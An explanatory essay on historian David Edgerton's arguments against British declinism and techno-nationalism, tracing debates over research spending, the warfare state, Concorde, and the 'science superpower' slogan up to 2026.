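# David Edgerton on techno-nationalism and Britain's claim to be a science superpower

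## The belief that Britain neglected science, and Edgerton's answer up to 2006

David Edgerton is a historian of technology, war and the British economy in the twentieth century. He took a chemistry degree at Oxford and a history doctorate at Imperial College London, according to his biography at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, and is now professor of the history of science and technology and of modern British history at King's College London. His books include *England and the Aeroplane* (1991), *Science, Technology and the British Industrial 'Decline'* (1996), *Warfare State* (2005) and *The Rise and Fall of the British Nation* (2018). In the first three he argues against the belief, long conventional wisdom in Britain, that the country lost its place in the world because its rulers neglected science.

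Edgerton treats the belief that Britain neglected science as a kind of declinism, the practice of explaining Britain's shrinking share of world output by national failings, such as a culture hostile to science and industry. The shrinking share is relative decline, which a country can go through while growing richer every year. Techno-nationalism is the belief that a nation's prosperity and power depend on its own inventions and its place at the technological frontier. It leads easily to declinism, because anyone who thinks that national science makes a nation rich will suspect that the science is at fault when growth is disappointing.

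### The case for neglect

The slow growth that the declinists tried to explain was real. In the 1950s British output grew by 3.2 per cent a year, while the countries that later formed the G7 averaged 5.5 per cent, and the gap was just as wide in the 1960s. These figures come from *The prophet of the new right*, Merrick's (2025) essay on the historian Correlli Barnett.

C. P. Snow, an experimental chemist turned novelist, gave the cultural explanation its most famous form in a lecture at Cambridge in May 1959. He argued that scientists and literary intellectuals read different books and almost spoke different languages (The New Atlantis, 2009). He thought that Britain was training too few scientists and engineers, and that literary people, who knew nothing of science, formed the core of the national elite. His evidence came largely from people he knew.

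Martin Wiener, an American historian, blamed the same elite in *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit* (1981) and traced the problem back to the nineteenth century. He held that public schools taught the sons of manufacturers to want a country house more than a factory. According to Ryder's *Trading places* (2011), Wiener described scores of tycoons who turned away from their mills to join the landed class, which denied the mills the investment that new technology required.

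Barnett went further than either. In *The Collapse of British Power* (1972) he traced the trouble to a "moral revolution" after the Napoleonic wars, which turned hard-headed traders into romantic humanitarians. In *The Audit of War* (1986) he used the files of the wartime production departments to attack the idea that British industry had performed well against Germany. Reviewing that book in the London Review of Books, the historian Paul Addison listed some of Barnett's findings: tanks that overheated their crews, aircraft that frightened the RAF rather than the enemy, unions that obstructed production, managers ignorant of modern methods, and a reliance on imports for the most advanced electronics and engineering. Barnett argued that Whitehall knew all this by 1945 and chose to build a welfare state instead of re-equipping industry.

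These books reached people with power. Keith Joseph, Margaret Thatcher's closest ministerial ally, gave every member of the Cabinet a copy of Wiener, according to Kidd (2018) in *Britain's 20th-century industrial revolution*, though Ryder adds that most of them groaned and only a few skimmed it. Joseph also called himself a Barnett supporter, and Michael Heseltine passed Barnett's books around the Cabinet in the 1990s. The minister Alan Clark recorded in his diary in October 1988 that Thatcher had read *The Audit of War*. Kealey (1995), in *Pride and fall*, credits the book with nudging her government into a vast expansion of higher education and many schemes to foster industrial technology, which is a lot to attribute to one book. Barnett's appeal crossed party lines. He wanted a state-led industrial policy, which made him an odd hero for free-marketeers, and Merrick counts the Marxist historian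 Perry Anderson among his enthusiastic readers.

### From the aeroplane to the research figures

Edgerton began his answer with aviation, the industry in which Britain was supposed to be most obviously backward. In *England and the Aeroplane* he argued that the British state had given aviation a very high priority from early on, because it suited the way Britain fought. Edgerton (1991), in *Liberal Militarism and the British State*, calls this way of fighting "liberal militarism". As a liberal, trading country, Britain did not want a mass conscript army on the Continental pattern, so it relied on machines, which it aimed at the enemy's industry and civilians as well as its armed forces. These machines required designers, laboratories and officials who understood them, so the state had to have technical expertise even if its ministers had not studied science.

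Edgerton's 1996 work widened the argument from aircraft to the whole economy. *Myths of decline* (Edgerton, 1996), an essay for the magazine *Prospect*, starts with what decline means. Before the First World War Britain had about 25 per cent of the world's manufactured exports; by the mid-1990s it had about 8 per cent. If a country that makes 25 of the world's 100 units of output doubles its production while everyone else quadruples theirs, it then makes 50 units out of 350. Its share has dropped to 14 per cent, although its people are much better off. Calling that a failure requires evidence that the country could have done better, and a falling share is not such evidence. Edgerton holds that most of Britain's relative decline came from other countries becoming more like Britain and only a small part from British shortcomings, but he offers no calculation for the split.

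He then argues from the declinists' own assumption that scientific education and research are the main causes of growth. Britain was for a long time the richest country in Europe. If the declinists are right about growth, Britain must at some point have supported a great deal of science and innovation, so it cannot always have neglected them.

Declinists can reply that the neglect came later. Perhaps practical men with little theory could build the first cotton mills, but dyes and electricity needed laboratories that Britain failed to provide. This position is coherent, but it requires British science to have declined, or at least fallen behind, at some definite time. Edgerton remarks that the usual explanations, taken literally, would have British science collapsing around 1870. Yet he points out in *The Rise and Fall of British Technology* that Britain was surely more technological after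 1870 than before, and the rest of the dispute is about numbers.

Those in the table come from Edgerton's *Prospect* essay, and he took them from his book of the same year.

| Measure | Britain | Germany | France | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' research spending from their own money, mid-1960s, as a percentage of what American firms spent | 15 | 14 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Scientists and technologists among graduates, mid-1950s (%) | 44 | 34 | 29 | 26 | – |
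| Holders of the two highest civil service grades with a scientific, mathematical or technical education, early 1970s (%) | 26 | 14 | – | 10 | – |

The first row matters most because it addresses an obvious objection. Analysts had long conceded that British industry did a lot of research and development (organised spending on new knowledge and on turning it into products), but they attributed this to government money for weapons and for prestige projects such as Concorde. They said Germany and Japan were ahead once that money was excluded. Edgerton excluded it and found that British firms still led until the late 1960s. The lead over Germany was small, at 15 to 14. The evidence is stronger when research and development is compared with the size of each country's manufacturing, since Britain stayed ahead of Germany and Japan on that measure into the early 1970s.

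The state's own effort came on top. Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, puts all British research and development at nearly 3 per cent of GDP in the late 1960s. Defence dominated the government's part of it. Between the wars the Air Ministry spent more on research than any other British organisation, including the chemical company ICI, the largest private funder. In the 1950s research took 15 per cent of the defence budget. (That is research as a share of defence spending; the share of all research that was military is a different number.)

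The table's 26 per cent figure for the civil service covers only the education of the most senior administrators and excludes the far more numerous scientific officers below them. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the belief that classicists ran Whitehall. Technical people also took part in big decisions. Wallace Akers, an ICI chemist, led the wartime atomic bomb project, and the minister above him, John Anderson, was also a chemist.

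### The warfare state

Edgerton brought all this together in *Warfare State: Britain, 1920–1970*. The publisher dates the book to 8 December 2005, though some library catalogues give 2006. "Warfare state" is his name for Britain's large apparatus of arms production, military research and expert staff, which he sets beside the familiar welfare state.

In *Warfare State*, Edgerton (2005) argues that Britain kept arms spending high between the wars and concentrated it on the most modern weapons, contrary to the old story that it disarmed and then appeased Hitler because it was weak. In an interview with Richards (2005), in *The might of the military tendency*, he explained that he meant high compared with earlier peacetime spending. The reviewer in Logos' *Warfare State* adds that Britain launched seven aircraft carriers before the Second World War, while Germany and Italy built none. The reviewer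 also writes that Britain's pre-war military budget was far greater than Germany's. Edgerton's argument does not depend on this claim, which cannot be right for the late 1930s, when Germany was rearming on a much larger scale.

By Edgerton's figures, any change in the British elite's priorities in the 1940s was towards the military. Reviewing Barnett's *The Lost Victory* (1995) in the London Review of Books, he pointed out that between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s welfare spending rose by about half while defence spending doubled. Defence took about 3 per cent of GDP in the 1920s and early 1930s, and about 7.7 per cent under Clement Attlee's Labour government, which Barnett accused of putting comfort before strength. In *Warfare State*, Edgerton finds that welfare spending did not regain its early-1930s level, relative to warfare spending, until 1970.

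Historians overlooked something this big partly because they were looking at the welfare state and asking about policies, parties and prominent ministers. The Ministry of Supply bought the weapons and ran much of the research, but Attlee thought of it as purely administrative and gave it to second-rank politicians. According to the Logos review, Edgerton found an "invisible industry" of 1.6 million workers that standard accounts of public ownership leave out, because historians counted nationalised companies and missed state investment in arms production.

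Historians of science concentrated on the research councils, which fund civil, academic research, mostly in universities, and overlooked the government's other research. In *What has British science policy really been*, a chapter in the British Academy's *Lessons from the History of UK Science Policy* (2019), Edgerton explains that ministries with now obscure names did most of the government's research. Many accounts credit the first research council, the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, with starting state support for science during the First World War, but the Navy had already helped to invent radio. In the Second World War, the supply ministries and the Admiralty ran the large radar and jet engine programmes, and the councils had a minor role. Treating the councils as the whole of government science makes the state seem to have come late to science and spent little on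 it.

Edgerton's most ingenious explanation for the belief is that scientists and engineers who wanted more money and influence had good reason to complain of neglect, and later historians took their complaints as evidence. Complaints about low research spending peaked in the early 1960s, just when spending was at its highest as a share of GDP. His main example is Snow, a scientist with a literary reputation and good access to government, whose own career contradicts his thesis. In *Warfare State* Edgerton therefore reads the constant claim that Britain was anti-technological as a sign of how strong its technocrats were. The inference is a little risky, because scientists in a country that really did neglect science would also complain, and it works only because he has the spending figures to support it.

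### What the critics accepted and what they did not

Barnett answered the *London Review of Books* piece in a letter to the editor. He wrote that it made no difference whether defence had grown faster than welfare since the 1930s, because together they had squeezed out investment in industry, and Britain bore both burdens while Germany spent nothing on defence. Edgerton replied that Barnett's argument worked only if one denied that Britain in the 1950s was richer than Germany, innovated more and exported more manufactures. Barnett said that these denials were absurd and that he had never believed them. His claim was that Britain had "muffed a unique opportunity" to modernise between 1945 and 1950, before its rivals had recovered. Edgerton said that he was delighted by this admission and that the argument of Barnett's book failed without those denials.

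Barnett's argument is not entirely refuted, because a country can be ahead of its rivals and still waste its lead. But he then has to show that welfare took resources industry could have used, and Edgerton's case is stronger on this point. Much of the new welfare spending moved money between households or replaced private spending on doctors. A shortage of steel held back industrial investment, but house-building did not use steel. Addison, who was not a follower of Edgerton, had already noted that investment in plant and machinery was 32 per cent higher in 1951 than in 1938.

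Barnett's case is stronger on schools. Addison granted him "much truth" about secondary education after 1944: the 70 per cent of children who went to secondary modern schools gained few or no skills or qualifications there. Edgerton's percentages of graduates and top officials don't address this, because a country can train plenty of engineers and still leave most of its workforce unskilled.

The military argument had a mixed reception. *England and the Aeroplane* (2005), a post on the military-history blog Airminded, judged Edgerton generally right about aviation but was less sure about the warfare state. Ramsay, in another piece titled *England and the Aeroplane*, asked why such a technological nation had too little political influence to stop governments from deregulating the City of London at the expense of manufacturing. Edgerton told Richards that his book was "a critique, not an indictment",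 and that denying the importance of welfare would be as wrong as ignoring warfare.

The hardest objection to answer is that large military laboratories, though good evidence that the state valued science, are poor evidence that civil industry got much out of it. One of Edgerton's own examples supports both his case and the objection. He cites the vast sums that the Attlee government put into civil aircraft to prove that it did back new technology, but he accepts that the aircraft were inadequate.

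David Sawers, a former government economist, disputed part of Edgerton's argument in *Industry's quick, quick, slow* (Times Higher Education, 1998). He accepted the research figures and agreed that low spending on science could not explain why British output grew more slowly than other countries'. But he thought Edgerton played down how slow that growth had been, since Britain ranked near the bottom for growth between 1870 and 1913 and again between 1950 and 1973. He also doubted the quality of the famous aircraft, because British interceptor fighters of the early 1930s were slower than American airliners of the same period. And he suspected that defence, nuclear power and civil aviation had taken many of the ablest scientists and engineers, whom ordinary firms could have used better.

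Edgerton had answered part of this in the book under review. British firms were already spending heavily on research by international standards in the 1960s, so a shortage of scientists was probably not holding them back. But this answer concerns the number of scientists, while Sawers was talking about talent, which neither man had a way to measure.

Edgerton's point about other countries catching up explains much of Britain's slow growth, because poorer countries can grow fast by adopting what richer ones already do. That accounts for the narrowing gap but not for why other countries overtook Britain, which by Edgerton's own account was the richest country in Europe only until the 1960s. Sawers guessed that poor management and bad government policy were to blame.

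## Why national invention did not bring national growth: the argument up to 2018

Sawers and Edgerton agreed that a lack of research did not cause Britain's slow growth. This challenges declinists and people who expect British inventors to make the country rich again, because both groups make the techno-nationalist assumption that a nation's own research drives its growth.

Edgerton attacked this assumption mainly in *Nations*, a chapter of his world history of technology, *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He returned to it in *National Capitalism*, a chapter of *The Rise and Fall of the British Nation* (2018), using post-war Britain as the test case.

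### How a country gets its techniques

Edgerton distinguishes innovation, the first use of a technique, from its spread and everyday use, because growth comes from that wider use. A better loom raises a country's output when its mills install it, whether its inventor was local or foreign. Edgerton suggests looking at the things around us and asking where they originated. He says that at most a small minority would be of local origin anywhere in the world.

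The innovating country doesn't even reliably get an early lead. Germans invented the petrol car, but by 1914 the United States was easily the largest producer. The Wright brothers flew in the United States in 1903, but by 1914 Britain, France and Germany had much larger air fleets.

So a country mostly gets richer by adopting techniques from a shared international pool, buying the machines and learning to run them. A poor country has a long backlog of techniques to adopt, so it can grow very fast without inventing much. A rich country has a shorter backlog and can invent more, but other countries will use its inventions too, just as it uses theirs.

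This creates a problem for the standard economic argument for state-funded research, which American economists developed in the late 1950s. A firm that pays for research can't keep all the benefit, because competitors copy the results. Firms therefore do too little research, and the government should pay for it instead. Edgerton points out that this argument works only if the country is sealed off from the rest of the world. Otherwise foreigners can copy the results too, which puts the government in the same position as the firm.

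In *Innovation and Economic Growth*, Cameron (1996) surveyed the evidence and found that spillovers from innovation between countries are significant, but that spillovers tend to be localised. A government that pays for research therefore probably keeps more of the benefit at home than Edgerton's argument suggests. Cameron also concluded that innovation contributes significantly to growth. Edgerton could accept this for the world as a whole, since he thinks global innovation may be the main cause of global growth.

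Edgerton makes an exception only for the United States. In the middle of the twentieth century it dominated both world production and world innovation, so Americans used a lot of what Americans had invented. Many studies found that American research promoted American growth. Edgerton thinks it was a mistake to expect the same in other countries.

In the 2018 book, Edgerton makes the point by imagining that Britain had become the fifty-first American state after the war, and that Washington had banned it from inventing anything or having an industrial policy. Every industrial area of the United States was richer than Britain, so he sees no reason why this state wouldn't have been richer too, by using what the other states had to offer. The thought experiment helps weaken the intuition that a country has to invent to be rich. But a fifty-first state would also have had American capital and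 free access to the American market, and these might explain most of the difference.

States could still have reasons other than growth to develop their own techniques. In the 1930s Germany made petrol from coal because it expected war to cut off its oil. The process never produced petrol at a competitive price, but it kept the Luftwaffe flying. Edgerton's argument is about prosperity, so a government can accept it and still pay for national technology for the sake of security.

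### Research spending and growth in four countries

British spending on research and development peaked at about 3 per cent of GDP in the early 1960s. According to Edgerton, this was a much greater commitment than that of any other country except the United States and the Soviet Union. The table shows this figure alongside output per worker in 1950, from John Bushnell, and the growth of output per worker in business, from *Productivity Growth in West Germany and the U.K.*

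| Country | Research spending as a share of output, early 1960s | Output per worker, 1950 (Britain = 100) | Growth of output per worker, 1960–73 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 3% | 100 | 3.6 |
| West Germany | well below Britain | 63 | 4.5 |
| Italy | well below Britain | 52 | 6.3 |
| Japan | well below Britain | – | 8.6 |

At these rates, output per worker rose over the thirteen years by 58 per cent in Britain and 77 per cent in West Germany, more than doubled in Italy and almost tripled in Japan. Of the four countries, Britain spent the largest share on research and grew the slowest. A similar pattern appeared in later decades. Spain was one of Europe's fastest-growing economies in the 1980s and 1990s while spending less than 1 per cent of GDP on research, and in the 1980s Italy overtook Britain in output per head, which Italians called *il sorpasso*.

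The comparison refutes the declinist assumption that slow growth proves too little research. It also makes it very hard to believe that national research is the main reason some countries grow faster than others. But it can't show that research is useless, because Italy, West Germany and Japan all started well behind Britain, as the column for 1950 shows. Poor countries have the most to copy and the least money for laboratories, so low research and fast growth would occur together even if every pound spent on research raised growth a little. To measure the effect of research, one would have to compare countries that started equally rich, or know how Britain would have grown with less research.

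Edgerton concludes only that there is no clear positive relationship between national innovation and national growth. He explains this with two rules of thumb, both of which have exceptions. Rich countries spend a larger share of their output on research than poor ones, and the fastest-growing countries are not the richest.

Catching up is a weaker explanation for Britain's own slow growth. By Edgerton's account, the United States was roughly twice as productive per head as Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, so Britain had plenty left to copy too. Nor does catching up explain how far Britain's neighbours pulled ahead. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, puts West German GDP per person at 62 per cent of the British level in 1950 and 9 per cent above it in 1973. By Bushnell's figures, West German output per worker was 29 per cent higher than Britain's by then. Edgerton doesn't explain what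 made the Germans better at adopting and improving techniques.

In *British Innovation Lessons*, a post for Higher Education Strategy Associates, the higher education policy writer Alex Usher accepts that British research failed to produce growth but finds Edgerton better at debunking the old explanation than at proposing a new one. Usher's own guesses, which he calls speculation, are that Britain started too few new firms, had too few skilled workers because its universities expanded late, and suffered from exclusion from the European Community. The last is doubtful, since British manufacturing did worse after Britain joined.

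Many economists would object that Edgerton separates research from imitation too sharply. Copying is difficult, but a firm with its own researchers can understand a foreign patent, judge which foreign machine to buy and adapt it to local conditions. If so, domestic research is valuable partly because it helps firms use foreign techniques. This is the best argument for research in a country that imports most of its techniques, and it fits Edgerton's emphasis on use.

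It makes post-war Britain more puzzling, though, because the western European country with the most research should have been the quickest to absorb American methods, and it wasn't. Perhaps too many British researchers were trying to beat American products instead of learning from them. Italy imported techniques on a large scale with little research of its own, but Britain would not have wanted to copy its method. According to Nuvolari and Vasta, Italy combined limited investment in science and technology with low real wages and heavy use of unskilled labour.

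### A nation that lasted thirty years

In *The Rise and Fall of the British Nation*, Edgerton argues that post-war governments cared so much about using British techniques, even when foreign ones were available, because they were building a national economy for the first time. Before 1945, he argues, Britain was the centre of an empire and of a worldwide trading system. It imported much of its food and invested heavily overseas. After the war, governments put up barriers to imports, paid farmers to grow more at home and made nationalised industries buy British equipment. Britain's exposure to the world economy fell until the late 1960s. The Thatcher governments opened the economy up again after 1979, and foreign firms bought much of it. The distinct British nation of Edgerton's title existed only from about 1945 to the 1970s.

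This national economy grew faster than Britain had ever grown before, and manufacturing still made up 36 per cent of output in 1960. Governments also put the nation ahead of the empire. Britain built a synthetic rubber plant in the 1950s although Malaya, then a British colony, was one of the world's largest growers of natural rubber. ICI spent £2 million on a factory to turn peanuts into artificial wool, and Harold Wilson, then the trade minister, wore a suit made of it. Production ended in 1957 because the fibre was weak when wet.

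Perry Anderson, whose histories of British capitalism Edgerton counts among the great declinist works, reviewed the book at length in New Left Review. He admired it, but objected that Edgerton never defines a nation and never measures British capitalism against its competitors, without even one table of comparative performance. The objection about measurement is too strong, because Edgerton does compare British cars, textiles and research with those of other countries, though in prose and mostly where the comparison suits him. The objection about definition has more force, because "nation" in the book sometimes seems to mean little more than a protected economy. Anderson thinks Britain never stopped being an imperial state, as its nuclear weapons and colonial wars show.

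Edgerton has not answered Anderson on this point, but he replied to a friendlier review by Scott Newton in Reviews in History. He wrote that most reviewers had concentrated on the nation after 1945, although a large part of the book is about the global capitalism that came before it. He meant the book to criticise historians who take a national economy for granted as much as to describe one.

### Concorde, the gas-cooled reactor and the Ministry of Technology

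British politicians of both parties believed their country had a special genius for invention. Wilson claimed in his memoirs that the post-war balance of payments would have looked very different if Churchill had secured proper royalties on radar, jet engines, antibiotics and nuclear research. Edgerton replies that none of these was uniquely British. But the belief led governments to spend heavily on inventions they expected the world to buy.

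The most famous was Concorde, a supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962. By the early 1970s more than 24,000 people in Britain were working on it. In the mid-1960s planners assumed the factories would build 150, but by late 1973 officials were advising ministers to stop at fourteen for commercial use. Only the two countries' nationalised airlines bought it, under political pressure and for less than it cost to make.

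The state-run Atomic Energy Authority promoted the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. In 1962 the Authority spent £50 million on civil research, about a third of the state's total. In 1965 the Labour government chose the design over American reactors after an assessment that the Authority had helped carry out. The first station, Dungeness B, was due in 1970, but the builders didn't finish it until 1983, at more than double the planned cost after adjusting for inflation. No foreign country ever bought a reactor of this design.

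David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, estimated in 1977 that the two programmes had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was more than twelve times what all British universities were spending on research and development. He called the programmes "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind".

These figures come from the historian Tom Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023), a study of why the two projects lasted so long. He found in the government's files that people inside Whitehall had doubted both projects early on. The Treasury thought in the early 1960s that Concorde could not compete with ordinary jets. It also suspected that the reactor assessment was biased, but felt it lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the engineers. When Treasury officials raised their doubts about the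 reactor, the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told them it would be unwise to disrupt the programme and risk the exports. The exports never came, but nobody could prove in advance that they wouldn't, and questioning a British design looked like sabotaging its sales.

Kelsey and Edgerton place Wilson's Ministry of Technology near the end of British techno-nationalism rather than at its height. Wilson set it up in 1964, the year after his speech on automation, to modernise industries such as machine tools and computers. The ministry tried to move research money out of defence, aircraft and nuclear power and into smaller projects that firms could sell. Edgerton noted in his *Prospect* essay that, from at least 1967, it did not believe British industry did too little research. In 1970 its officials told their new Conservative minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project".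 Rippon left most of their case out of his paper to the Cabinet, and the project survived.

Kelsey agrees with Henderson that engineers had too much influence over ministers and that departments kept useful doubts to themselves, but disagrees that Whitehall learned nothing. By 1977 the Cabinet's own policy unit was recommending a switch to American reactors, but the government ignored this advice and built two more British ones.

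Better procedures might not have saved the projects. Kelsey compares the Atomic Energy Authority with NASA, the American space agency. Both had lavish funding, an inspiring goal and a lot of freedom from politicians. The difference, he argues, was that the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, while Britain was competing with the United States, which did 69 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960. He thinks the British reactor might have sold abroad without American competition.

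Kelsey is not wholly independent of Edgerton. He thanks Edgerton for his help, and Kelsey's article for Research Professional News describes him as a visiting fellow in history at King's. But his evidence comes from government files, so other historians can check it. A bigger worry is that Henderson picked these two projects because they were such bad investments, so they don't prove that national technology never pays.

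Edgerton's less famous examples are more persuasive, because the inventions worked and were wanted worldwide. In the 1960s researchers in Britain devised fibre-optic cable and packet switching, which became a key part of the internet. An engineer at the British company EMI developed the CT scanner. In Edgerton's words, "Lives were changed, but the economy was not." American rivals tended to overtake the British companies because they moved faster and had a larger, richer home market.

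### The reversal of the 1970s

British manufacturing essentially stopped growing in the early 1970s. In the full version of his review, published in Spanish as *La Gran Bretaña de Edgerton* (2022), Anderson argues that Edgerton can't explain this. Anderson lists the failed reactors, aircraft and hovercraft, and the shipyards that Germany and Japan overtook in the 1950s, and concludes that the book's own evidence contradicts its story of success. The failed inventions don't contradict it, because Edgerton's main point is that the economy grew well while the national inventions failed.

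Edgerton has more trouble explaining the sudden reversal, which he attributes to governments removing the protection. British car production peaked in 1972. By the late 1970s, European cars were entering Britain tariff-free, and the output of British Leyland, the main British-owned manufacturer, had halved. The loss of protection explains when the crisis came, but not why British Leyland lost to Renault and Volkswagen, which were selling in the same open market.

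Anderson's explanation is the City of London, which he says had long put finance ahead of industry. The City gets little more than a page in the book. Edgerton had already rejected this view in *Why the left must abandon the myth of British decline*, an October 2021 New Statesman essay that Anderson cites. The essay describes a post-war City that mostly served British business and held much more British government debt than foreign debt. It attributes the City's present dominance of the economy to the Thatcher years. If Edgerton is right about the debt, Anderson can't use the modern City to explain a crisis that came before it.

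Britain's record after 1979 is a further test of whether national research drives national growth. In that year Britain was still one of the most research-intensive economies in the world, according to *The Second Coming of UK Industrial Strategy* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The state then withdrew from much of its applied research, and private firms cut theirs too. Britain's economy recovered, although a techno-nationalist would have expected it to fall further behind. Crafts (2011) found that by 2007 its GDP per head was just above the French and West German levels. Much else changed in those years, so the recovery doesn't show that cutting research did any good. The *Issues* article draws the opposite lesson from the decade after the financial crisis, when productivity growth was historically low, and calls for Britain to rebuild its industrial research.

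## The "science superpower" slogan and Edgerton's reply since 2019

From 2019 British governments promised to rebuild the country's research under the slogan "science superpower". Much of the enthusiasm came from Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union and became Boris Johnson's chief adviser. According to an essay in the Dublin Review of Books, he hoped that far more state money for fields such as quantum computing and molecular biology would make Britain an educational and scientific superpower.

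Johnson took up the phrase within weeks of becoming prime minister. *The London Economic* quoted him as wanting Britain "to continue to be a global science superpower" after it left the EU. In August 2019 he ordered a fast-track visa for scientists, and the Royal Society of Biology replied that scientists also had to want to come to Britain (RSB, 2019). Researchers had reason to worry about leaving the EU, because half of British academic research involved international collaboration, much of it with EU partners (Prospect, *Why the government's dreams of techno-nationalist glory are really a throwback*, 2020).

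Ministers never settled whether Britain was already a science superpower. Johnson wanted it to "continue" as one, while ministers hoped to "cement" the status in a 2020 press release (UK government, *Government fires up R&D across the country*). By 2022 it was an ambition for 2030, and the phrase had grown to "science and tech superpower" (Holmes, *Delivering a UK Science and Technology Strategy*, 2022). A House of Lords committee that looked into it got no clear answer either. Its member Lord Krebs told the House that some witnesses thought Britain was already a science superpower and others thought the slogan meaningless (Hansard, *Science and Technology Superpower (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate*, 2023). The committee wanted to keep the ambition but warned that without delivery it would be "just an empty slogan" (UK Parliament, *Unfocused science and technology strategy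 risks "science superpower" becoming an empty slogan*, 2022).

### The policies behind the phrase

Johnson promised to raise public research spending from £14.9 billion to £22 billion a year by 2024–25, and his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, was to run a new strategy office, according to Times Higher Education's *PM to lead council setting 'strategic direction' for UK science*. His government also aimed to raise total spending on research and development, by firms and the state together, from about 1.7 per cent of GDP to 2.4 per cent by 2027. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics revised its estimates sharply upwards because it had been missing a lot of research by small firms. On the new figures, Britain had already passed 2.4 per cent, apparently during the years of stagnation that the extra research was supposed to end.

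Cummings's own project was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, modelled on Darpa, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. The Spectator asked whether the new agency might be his biggest legacy. The government gave it £800 million in total, about a twentieth of what the state was then spending on research each year.

Rishi Sunak's government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. A month later the department published a framework whose "single mission" was superpower status, as the minister recalled in the UK government's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2024).

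Labour mostly dropped the phrase after it won the 2024 election, though the Liberal Democrats still used it in *Making Britain a science superpower* (2025). Labour's first science secretary, Peter Kyle, used it occasionally and also talked of an "AI superpower", according to Times Higher Education's *Drop 'science superpower' slogan, Wellcome urges UK government* (2025). By then the Wellcome Trust, a large research charity, was urging ministers to drop the slogan because it did not appeal to the public and irritated foreign partners. Labour kept the spending, however, and Vallance, by then science minister, secured a record £86 billion for public research between 2026 and 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026). That averages £21.5 billion a year over four years, slightly less than Johnson had promised for 2024–25.

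Andy Burnham abolished the science department on his first day as prime minister, in July 2026, and moved its research work into the business department. In October he set a new goal for Britain, "to be the world's leading innovation nation", and said he thought it was "already close" (Research Agenda, *Burnham sets "national goal" to be the world's leading innovation nation*, 2026). He also complained that too many British inventions "were scaled up somewhere else". Johnson, a Conservative with a different slogan, had made the same complaint in 2020 about the brilliant British discovery that "disappears to California".

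Supporters of the new goal also use the old kind of history. Terry (2026), in *Britain should rediscover its role as the world's innovation nation*, starts with Tim Berners-Lee's proposal for the World Wide Web and goes on to list the steam engine, the telephone, penicillin and several others. But Berners-Lee made his proposal at an international laboratory near Geneva, and Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in the United States. These examples show that Britons can invent things, but they are odd evidence for what a national research policy can do.

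### Research as a cheap industrial policy

Edgerton first replied in September 2019, in an essay for the LSE Impact Blog that is more about the policy than the phrase. He explains how ministers came to expect so much from universities. After the cuts to departmental and industrial research, the research councils accounted for a growing share of the research the state still funded. Politicians began to look to the councils for inventions that would produce growth, and the councils began to argue that they could supply them. Talk of entrepreneurial universities and Silicon Valley became common.

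Research policy thus became a substitute for industrial policy. An active industrial policy would upset the status quo, since it could mean favouring some industries over others or stopping foreign firms from buying British ones. Hardly anyone objects to paying for a laboratory, and Edgerton stresses that it is cheap. His example is a £50 million centre for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick that researchers in Manchester had isolated. Ministers made a huge fuss of it. If graphene's potential was as great as they said, he writes, £50 million was paltry when £50 billion bought "a short-distance railway", evidently the HS2 line.

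The comparison is funny but a bit unfair. Laboratories cost less than railways, and it made sense to start small with a material whose uses nobody yet knew. But it shows that ministers were talking about a tiny bet as if it were an enormous one.

Research policy has become more expensive. By 2026 the science department had a budget of £14 billion a year and the business department £4 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). *What makes the UK industrial innovation system different?* (Leal-Ayala, Castañeda-Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), a Cambridge University study for the science department, reports that tax relief for firms' research grew from 0.07 per cent of GDP in 2011 to 0.32 per cent in 2021. With direct grants and contracts added, it found, British support for business research was the most generous in the OECD,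 a group of mostly rich countries. Edgerton's word "cheap" therefore needs some qualification, but the two departments' budgets support his larger point that research had taken the place of industrial policy.

In 2020 Edgerton told Prospect that the government was overstating Britain's strengths, because British innovation had tailed off in the 1970s and had produced few major breakthroughs since. One exception is the Arm processor, which is in most of the world's mobile phones. A Japanese company bought Arm in 2016.

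When Cummings left Downing Street that November, Edgerton wrote a *Guardian* article attacking the hope that Britain could be the next Silicon Valley. The *Prospect* article explains why copying Darpa, the obvious way to build one, might disappoint. Darpa's inventions made Americans rich because the United States also had plenty of capital, quick ways of spreading new techniques, simple bankruptcy rules and a huge home market. An £800 million agency can't reproduce those conditions by copying Darpa's methods.

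### A large Canada

On his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones, a physicist who writes about research policy, quotes Edgerton's best-known line on the subject, that Britain is "a large Canada, not a small USA". Jones tested the superpower claim in late 2022 using shares of the world total for three measures: spending on research and development in 2019, the most highly cited scientific papers, and value added (what firms produce minus what they buy in) in industries that rely on science and technology.

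| | Research and development (%) | Most highly cited papers (%) | Value added in knowledge-intensive industries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 32 | 25 |
| China | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| European Union | 16 | 29 | 18 |
| Japan | 8.2 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| South Korea | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Britain | 2.5 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Canada | 1.4 | – | 1.2 |

In the last column, Britain's output is about twice Canada's and about a tenth of the United States'. Population explains part of these differences. There are roughly five Americans for every Briton, so the United States produces nearly twice as much per person in these industries as Britain, while Canada produces about a fifth less. Edgerton's comparison therefore holds per person as well as in total.

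Newer figures on company research are similar. Leal-Ayala and colleagues count 63 British-owned companies among the world's 2,000 biggest corporate spenders on research in 2023. These companies spent €35.4 billion, or 2.8 per cent of the €1,257 billion total. The British-owned share was 0.6 per cent in software and 0.046 per cent in computer and telecoms hardware.

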